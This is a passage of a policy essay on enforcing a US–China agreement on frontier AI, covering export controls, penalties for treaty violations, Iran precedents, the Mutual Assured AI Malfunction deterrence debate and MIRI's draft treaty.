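The controls seem to slow China's AI development. DeepSeek has said that a shortage of chips holds it back, and Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, according to a forecast cited by Anthropic. A larger lead could also make room for more safety work. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the further ahead the leading team is, the more precautions it can take and still win the race.

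But a government with room for caution may not use it. Trump has refused to slow down despite claiming a lead of at least a year. A different president could make better use of the same lead, which is the best reason to preserve it.

Controls also leave the country that imposes them free to race. In the starting example of the treaty inequality, W is 100, C is 40 and D is −20, which gives a critical detection probability of 50%. If controls lower China's W to 60, inspectors need only a 25% chance of catching China in time. But American leaders might think a weaker China makes their own success more likely. If that belief raises their W to 130, inspectors need a 60% chance of catching the United States.

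China might also find a treaty less attractive if the controls continued after it signed, because it would be promising to stay behind. Suppose this lowers C for China from 40 to 20. With W at 60, the critical probability is (60 − 20)/(60 + 20), or 50% again, so the controls have not helped. Export controls are therefore most useful to a treaty if the United States is prepared to lift some of them once China accepts inspections.

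### Controls as a bargaining chip

The United States has traded away export controls before, but not for safety. It allowed H200 sales to China in return for a quarter of the revenue, without asking for inspections of Chinese data centres or limits on training runs. This was a wasted opportunity, since 880,000 chips would have been a substantial offer.

The bills in the defence package would make the controls more reliable but less negotiable. Now, a president can loosen them in a single meeting, so China has good reason to court Trump and wait. A ban written into law would remove that incentive, but it would also prevent the president from offering Blackwell chips in exchange for inspections. An 18-month ban would balance these aims better than a permanent one, particularly if Congress allowed an earlier exception for a verified agreement.

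### Will China build its own?

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that keeping the company out of China lets Huawei grow in a protected home market, improve its chips and eventually set global standards. Nvidia would earn billions from the sales he wants to allow, but the argument doesn't depend on his motives. DeepSeek plans to train its next flagship model, V5, mainly on Huawei chips. If it succeeds in 2027, it will show that a Chinese laboratory can train a leading model without American hardware.

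China wanted its own chip industry long before the controls. Anthropic argues that the controls did not cause China's push to build one, citing the Made in China 2025 strategy, which launched in 2015. But the controls have probably made that push more urgent. Before 2022, Chinese AI companies could buy from Nvidia and ignore inferior domestic chips, but now they have to help Huawei improve. Rhodium Group describes faster Chinese self-reliance as a downside that American officials have implicitly accepted.

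How long the controls remain effective depends on how quickly China can catch up, and the evidence so far favours the controls. The Financial Times reported that the share of usable chips on the production line for Huawei's AI processors had risen from 20% to 40% in about a year. That is impressive progress, but most of the chips were still defective. The Hindustan Times article puts China at least ten years behind in making the best chips. If that is right, controls could remain effective throughout the period in which many developers expect superintelligence.

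Toolmakers and their governments have made a similar argument about servicing. They told American officials that if the toolmakers withdrew their engineers, Chinese engineers trained on the same machines would soon replace them, and foreign companies would no longer see what the factories were doing. The toolmakers have money at stake, but losing that visibility would make a treaty harder to verify, because inspectors counting new Chinese chips would benefit from foreign engineers who already knew the production lines.

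### Rare earths

China can also restrict exports. It refines most of the world's rare earths, metals used in strong magnets for cars, missiles and industrial machines, and dominates the supply of other minerals that chipmakers need. When BIS tightened its controls in December 2024, China quickly restricted exports of critical minerals to American military users, according to The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024).

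The United States and China had a larger dispute over export controls in 2025. China announced broad controls on rare earths after the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its restrictions to companies owned by firms on its blacklist. Under the truce that followed, China suspended its new controls, and BIS (2025) suspended its ownership rule for a year. The United States backed away from an export control because China could retaliate, so American controls on China are less one-sided than they first appear.

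China's Commerce Ministry called the rule of 16 November an abuse of export controls and threatened countermeasures. Xi still received Trump warmly in Shenzhen three days later. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* quotes the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero as saying that China needs to stop the spiral of new controls and should hold off on restricting rare earths, because that would destroy the truce. The next deadline for extending the truce is 10 January 2027.

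Retaliation harms both sides without slowing either side's AI development. A shortage of magnets would hurt American carmakers and weapons manufacturers long before it stopped a training run. It could also make American leaders feel more threatened and lead them to speed up their AI projects. Retaliation is more useful as a threat that limits how far Washington tightens its controls, provided China never has to carry it out.

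### Safety or containment?

Every new control makes it harder for an American official to persuade Chinese leaders that a joint limit on AI is about safety. They already suspect that calls for a slowdown are meant to keep China in second place. American policy gives them grounds for this suspicion, since Anthropic and others openly recommend combining tighter controls with safety talks. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement of the November rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule's purpose as protecting national security and does not mention loss of control.

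China will still talk about AI while export controls are in force, at least about measures that require little of it. Trump and Xi discussed AI on the day the rule took effect, and the next day Bessent announced their understanding about human involvement in military decisions. A limit on frontier training would require much more of China, and its leaders would want to know whether chip exports would resume if they agreed.

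On balance, export controls are effective at slowing a rival but not at ending a race. They work without China's consent, and China has no quick substitute for the best American chips. But they give neither government a reason to trust the other, and they may encourage the United States to believe it can win. Their value to a safety agreement depends on Washington using the delay and offering access to chips in exchange for inspections. That offer will become less attractive to China as Huawei's chips improve.

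## Penalties for a great power that breaks the rules

If inspectors discover that the United States or China is training a forbidden model in a hidden data centre, the other parties' response determines D, the value of cheating when they find out in time. A penalty can deter the violator only if the violator expects the others to impose it.

In the treaty section's starting example, a successful cheat is worth 100 to a government, compliance 40 and discovery (D) −20. Suppose the other parties threaten a penalty that would lower D to −140, but the government sees only a one in four chance that they will impose it. D is then −50 on average, and inspectors need a 40% chance of timely detection to deter cheating. If the government were certain of a penalty that lowered D to −60, they would need only 37.5%. A moderate penalty that the government expects can therefore deter more than a severe one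 it doubts, which matters here because threats against a great power are hard to make believable.

### From exposure to armed attack

| Penalty | Who could impose it | How soon it hurts | Cost to those who impose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public exposure | Inspectors, governments, whistleblowers | Days | May reveal intelligence sources |
| Loss of shared benefits | The treaty's members | Weeks to months | Small |
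| Cut-off of chips and chipmaking equipment | Mainly the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea | Months to years, as existing chips age | Lost sales, retaliation |
| Trade and financial sanctions | Large economies, above all the United States and the European Union | Months to years | Lost trade, higher prices |
| Resuming a rival AI programme | The other leading AI power | Months | Brings back the dangers of a race |
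| Sabotage | Countries with strong intelligence services | Hours to weeks | Retaliation |
| Armed attack | Countries with long-range forces | Hours | War, possibly nuclear |

Most of these penalties would hurt a small country far more than the United States or China. Exposure seems to have helped reduce China's emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11, but China had little to gain from those emissions. A government that expected to win an AI race would put up with the embarrassment of being exposed. A small country could lose most of its AI services if it lost access to the members' shared computing centres, but the United States and China have their own.

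The United States already withholds the best chips from China, so it can't threaten to do so as a new penalty. If it sold China some of them in exchange for inspections, it could threaten to stop those sales. Taiwan and the Netherlands could in theory cut off supplies to the United States, but both depend on American military protection. Whichever country broke the rules could probably finish its training run on the chips it already had.

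Sanctions on a large economy are slow and expensive. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves. The Russian economy shrank by less than 3% that year and grew the next, and the war continued. China's economy is about eight times as large as Russia's. In April 2025, the United States raised its tariffs on most Chinese goods to 145%, and China raised its own to 125%. About a month later, both agreed to cut them by 115 percentage points. If neither government could bear the cost of a trade dispute for long, a country that broke AI rules would doubt that either would bear a similar cost to punish it for a data centre.

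The most natural response is for the other leading power to restart its own AI programme, because it can do so without anyone's permission. But as Gan's model showed, a government that thinks a race would be deadly may not carry out a threat to restart.

### The Security Council veto

Only the UN Security Council can order every country to impose sanctions, or authorise force against a country that has not attacked anyone. Either decision needs nine of the Council's 15 votes, and any of the five permanent members can veto it. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council recommends a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on sanctions or force. In February 2022, Russia vetoed a resolution against its own invasion of Ukraine. The General Assembly condemned the invasion by 141 votes to 5, but it could only recommend action.

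Permanent members can also protect smaller countries from UN enforcement. In March 2024 Russia, which was receiving North Korean ammunition, vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored UN sanctions on North Korea. Because of the veto, the Security Council can't punish the United States or China for breaking an AI treaty unless the violator consents, and it may fail to punish a country that either of them wants to shield. Other governments can still impose their own sanctions, as they did on Russia.

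The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran made sure that no permanent member of the UN Security Council could use its veto to block the return of sanctions. The Council lifted its sanctions on Iran, but any participant in the deal could complain that Iran had seriously broken it. The sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could restore them by vetoing that resolution.

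An AI treaty could use the same rule to suspend a violator's benefits. The United States and China accepted that rule in 2015, when the penalty would fall on Iran. They would be much more reluctant to accept it if they could be penalized themselves, although they might accept it for modest penalties such as losing access to foreign chips.

### What happened to Iran

Governments have tried almost every penalty in the table on Iran. Iran had promised under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build nuclear weapons, but it hid a uranium enrichment plant until an opposition group exposed it in 2002. The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency found Iran in non-compliance in 2005, and the Security Council imposed its first sanctions in December 2006. Scher and colleagues note that the United States and Israel reportedly also attacked Iran's nuclear programme with Stuxnet, a computer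 worm that destroyed many of its enrichment centrifuges in 2010. Iran agreed to strict limits on the programme in July 2015, more than eight years after the first sanctions.

President Trump withdrew from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran in 2018 and restored American sanctions, although inspectors had repeatedly confirmed that Iran was complying. Iran began to exceed the deal's limits a year later, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, not far below the roughly 90% that weapons makers prefer. Sanctions give a country no reason to comply if they stay in place regardless of what it does.

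On 12 June 2025, the International Atomic Energy Agency's board again found Iran in non-compliance, partly because it had not explained traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States joined nine days later. Iran fired missiles at Israeli cities and at an American air base in Qatar before a ceasefire on 24 June. Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency, and inspectors could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%.

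Britain, France and Germany used the 30-day procedure that August, and the UN sanctions returned at the end of September. Russia and China refused to recognise them. The procedure had got around the veto, but it could not make an unwilling great power enforce the sanctions. On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again.

The American strike of June 2025 damaged Iran's nuclear plants, but it also left inspectors unable to monitor the uranium, and a new war began eight months later. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the strike as a precedent for enforcing a ban on superintelligence in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website for their book. The page's heading for this section, "This method has worked before," is too generous. Scher and colleagues cite a similar case in Iraq, which the United States bombed in 1998 after Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors.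 The inspectors did not return for four years.

Iran's case shows that powerful countries can repeatedly set back a weaker state's programme if they are willing to use force. They could do the same to a small country that tried to build superintelligence, and its data centres would be easier to hit than Fordow, Iran's enrichment plant inside a mountain. But Iran had no nuclear weapons and could not strike American cities. China has roughly 600 nuclear warheads, and the United States has thousands. North Korea also faced heavy sanctions, but nobody bombed it after it tested a nuclear device. A government that expects an attack on its AI project may decide to finish it quickly and in secret.

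### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that, despite this danger, nuclear-armed rivals would sabotage each other's superintelligence projects before they succeeded, for fear of defeat or a loss of control. If every government expected this, none would try for dominance. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers hold back because each could destroy the other in return.

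The attacks would begin with covert sabotage, then escalate to open cyberattacks, missile strikes on data centres and finally wider hostilities. To keep this standoff stable, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that governments explain in advance what would provoke them, build data centres far from cities, avoid making the centres too hard to attack, and let rivals check what the centres are used for.

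*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a later defence of the idea, stresses that MAIM does not depend on retaliation. A government disables a dangerous project before it is finished, so its forces need not survive a first strike, and it need not admit responsibility. Sabotage also avoids the weakness of threatening to restart a race, because a government that feared superintelligence would have more reason to sabotage a rival's project.

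#### Where is the red line?

A threat works best if the other side knows what would trigger it. For Hendrycks and Khoja, the main trigger is an "intelligence recursion", in which a huge number of AI systems design their successors without human researchers.

According to MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), this line comes too late and is too vague. AI speeds up research a little more with each generation, so a developer can approach full automation in small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack. A recursion might also move too fast for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections it takes months or years. They add that vague threats can also work. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no one has tested that threat by taking down the American power grid.

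The critics' point about small steps looks stronger after the events of 2026. METR has attributed most of a recent acceleration in Anthropic's progress to AI, and no government has publicly threatened the company's data centres in response. MIRI would draw the line earlier, at building advanced chip factories or large concentrations of computing power, both of which are easier to see. A treaty limit on training runs would also give governments an agreed line, if they could measure the runs.

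#### What can a rival see?

Jason Ross Arnold's essay *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) warns that spies may watch chips and data centres, which are visible, and miss better algorithms, which can matter as much. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025, partly because its developers had needed much less computing power than the officials expected. Spies would also have to follow many laboratories at once. A spy who learns how close a rival is to superintelligence may also be able to steal the rival's method.

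Even good intelligence could cause many unnecessary attacks if dangerous projects are rare. Suppose one large project in 20 is a real bid for dominance, and intelligence services flag 90% of these bids but also 10% of harmless projects. Out of 1,000 projects, they would correctly flag 45 and wrongly flag 95, so about two thirds of the alarms would be false. Arnold fears that each side might strike on such evidence because it expects the other to strike first.

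Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence would create these dangers, with or without their proposals. They want governments to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, which would reduce mistakes. Their reply is a fair answer to the claim that MAIM makes the race worse, but MAIM would still not be safe. MIRI also finds the argument circular, because a government can't convincingly threaten sabotage to obtain inspections if it needs those inspections to see when a rival crosses the line. Inspections that both sides accept for other reasons would solve this problem, so MAIM would probably work better as a supplement to a treaty than as a substitute for one.

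#### Can sabotage stop a project?

Hendrycks and Khoja have good reasons to think AI projects are vulnerable. These projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in large, hot buildings that a developer can't easily put underground. Security at most laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could block the chip supply chain for months or years.

But sabotage may damage an AI project without stopping it. Developers save copies of a model during training and can go back to one from before an attack. MIRI says that even Stuxnet, in its successful attack, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games described in *Refining MAIM*, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both but stopped neither. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, add that a country could rebuild its data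 centres, move training elsewhere or spread it over many sites.

RAND's Iskander Rehman and colleagues, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, make a more basic objection. A state that complies gives up its project anyway, so it may as well cheat if being sabotaged would leave it only slightly worse off. For example, if compliance (C) is worth 40 in the treaty inequality, sabotage (D) is worth 35, and W is 100, the critical detection probability is 60/65, or 92%. To deter cheating, a rival would have to be almost certain to find and stop the project.

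Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can be useful even against a government determined to race. That government would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow its research, and its refusal to stop would reveal its intentions. Both effects would gain time. But to deter the government in the first place, a rival would probably have to threaten other things the government values, such as its power grid or armed forces. MIRI warns that threatening to punish a country in this way is more likely to lead to war than threatening only to stop a project.

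Protecting AI projects makes the standoff more dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if laboratories became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain. A supporter of MAIM might therefore want weaker security, and Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists forgoing the highest level of cybersecurity among the policies that would follow. But poor security makes it easier for criminals and other governments to steal a dangerous model. Frelinger and Mueller instead recommend making the AI industry more resilient, so that an attacker would have less to gain.

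#### Would the attacks stay limited?

Delaney's list of possible attacks starts with cyberattacks and covert sabotage, such as hiring criminals to cut a data centre's cables. Next come assassinations of AI researchers, then conventional missile strikes, and finally a nuclear explosion high above the United States, which would produce an electromagnetic pulse that disables electronics across a wide area. A government could stop after any step and give its rival time to negotiate.

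A great power might not see an attack on its AI data centres as a penalty for breaking the rules. Wildeford and Delaney note that the United States' 2018 nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so fear of that response might deter the saboteur. Missiles that can reach the United States from China normally carry nuclear warheads, so American commanders could not safely assume that one aimed at a data centre was conventional. AI data centres also serve hospitals, banks and armed forces, so an attack could do more harm than its planners intended.

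Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change. Mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930, and governments might likewise come to see a bid for superintelligence as an act of war and sabotaging it as self-defence. Until then, training a frontier model is a normal business activity, and a leader who attacked a company for doing it would have great difficulty convincing anyone, including the victim, that the attack was defensive.

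Delaney tries to estimate how likely MAIM is to slow an American project by at least six months. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. If it did expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it would carry out attacks serious enough to delay the project, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. These figures can be combined into four outcomes:

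| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| China does not expect to lose its power | 30% |
| China expects it but does not seriously disrupt the project | 28% |
| China disrupts the project and the United States does not back down | 17% |
| China disrupts the project and the United States backs down | 25% |

Delaney's figures are one analyst's judgement, but they show how dangerous MAIM could be even if China were willing to act. Delaney estimates that the United States would refuse to back down in two of every five cases in which China seriously disrupted the project. Some of those confrontations could become wars. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, assurances and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. These would be safer, but they would give a government less protection from a rival determined to win.

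### Penalties in the MIRI draft

MIRI's draft treaty combines ordinary diplomacy with a right to use force. A member that suspected a violation would notify the accused country, which would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. In five days, 100,000 H100 chips at full speed could do about 40 times the computation the draft allows for a training run, or roughly twice what GPT-4 took. At today's level of AI, the other members could safely wait for the answer.

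If the country's explanation was unsatisfactory, the Executive Council could demand extra monitoring, order the country to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. But because the Council acts by consensus, the United States or China could block a finding that it had broken the treaty, just as it can veto a UN Security Council resolution.

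The draft avoids this deadlock by letting any member take protective actions on its own if it has credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence. Except in emergencies, the member should first try measures such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. Any attack must be necessary and proportionate, limit harm to civilians and stop once the threat is gone. The attacker would have to explain publicly what it was targeting and what would end the attack. Other members, including the target, would promise not to retaliate against an attack that met these conditions.

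The Council would review an attack afterwards, but the United States or China could also block a ruling against itself. So one great power could bomb the other without a neutral body having to judge the evidence, either before or after. A panel of experts from other countries could at least publish its own assessment of the evidence. The panel could not stop an attack, but its assessment would make it harder for a government with weak evidence to win support.

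#### Countries outside the agreement

Countries that never joined the treaty could face the same attacks, even though a treaty can't bind a country that has not agreed to it. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, which refers to cases where "an armed attack occurs". Many international lawyers accept that a country may act against an attack that is about to happen, but far fewer would extend this to a data centre whose product might become dangerous in a year or two.

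MIRI's technical governance team hopes that force will rarely be necessary. In a forum post on countries outside the agreement, it proposes offering them supervised access to the members' computing centres, technical help and a contribution towards monitoring costs. Members would cut off chip supplies to countries that still refused. They would also ban imports of those countries' AI services, so that companies there could not undercut competitors that followed the safety rules.

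Members would also forbid their citizens to fund, teach or assist banned research anywhere in the world. A researcher who moved abroad to continue it would risk arrest. Former AI developers could receive paid positions in safer fields. A small country would struggle to build a frontier project without foreign chips or experts, and its existing chips would wear out. These penalties would place little burden on members and work without bombing anyone. They would be much less effective against China, which makes its own chips and trains its own experts, or against the United States.

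### Could enforcement start the war it is meant to prevent?

The strongest argument against military enforcement is that it could turn a dispute over a training run into a nuclear war. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that enforcing a ban might require force and possibly war, and they want governments to say so in advance so that no one miscalculates. They also argue that a leader who understood the danger would not want to build superintelligence, and that even a leader who didn't would hesitate to defy a coalition of great powers.

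Whether a strike is worth the risk depends on how likely a government thinks a catastrophe is. Suppose it puts the chance that the strike leads to nuclear war at 20%, and considers a loss of control over superintelligence five times as bad as that war. The strike must then reduce the chance of losing control by more than four percentage points. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that superintelligence built with current methods would almost certainly kill everyone, so by their estimate a strike that stopped its development would easily meet this threshold. A leader who put the danger at 2% would not order one, because it could remove at most two points of risk. A strike that only delayed the project would have to remove the same four points during the delay, which is much harder.

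Two governments that both feared superintelligence would have little reason to attack each other. The danger is greatest when only one government fears it. That government would see a strike on the other's AI development as self-defence, while the other would see an unprovoked attack on a valuable industry and might retaliate. A coalition could avoid much of this risk by using force only against countries without nuclear weapons, but then the two countries most likely to build superintelligence would face only the weaker penalties.
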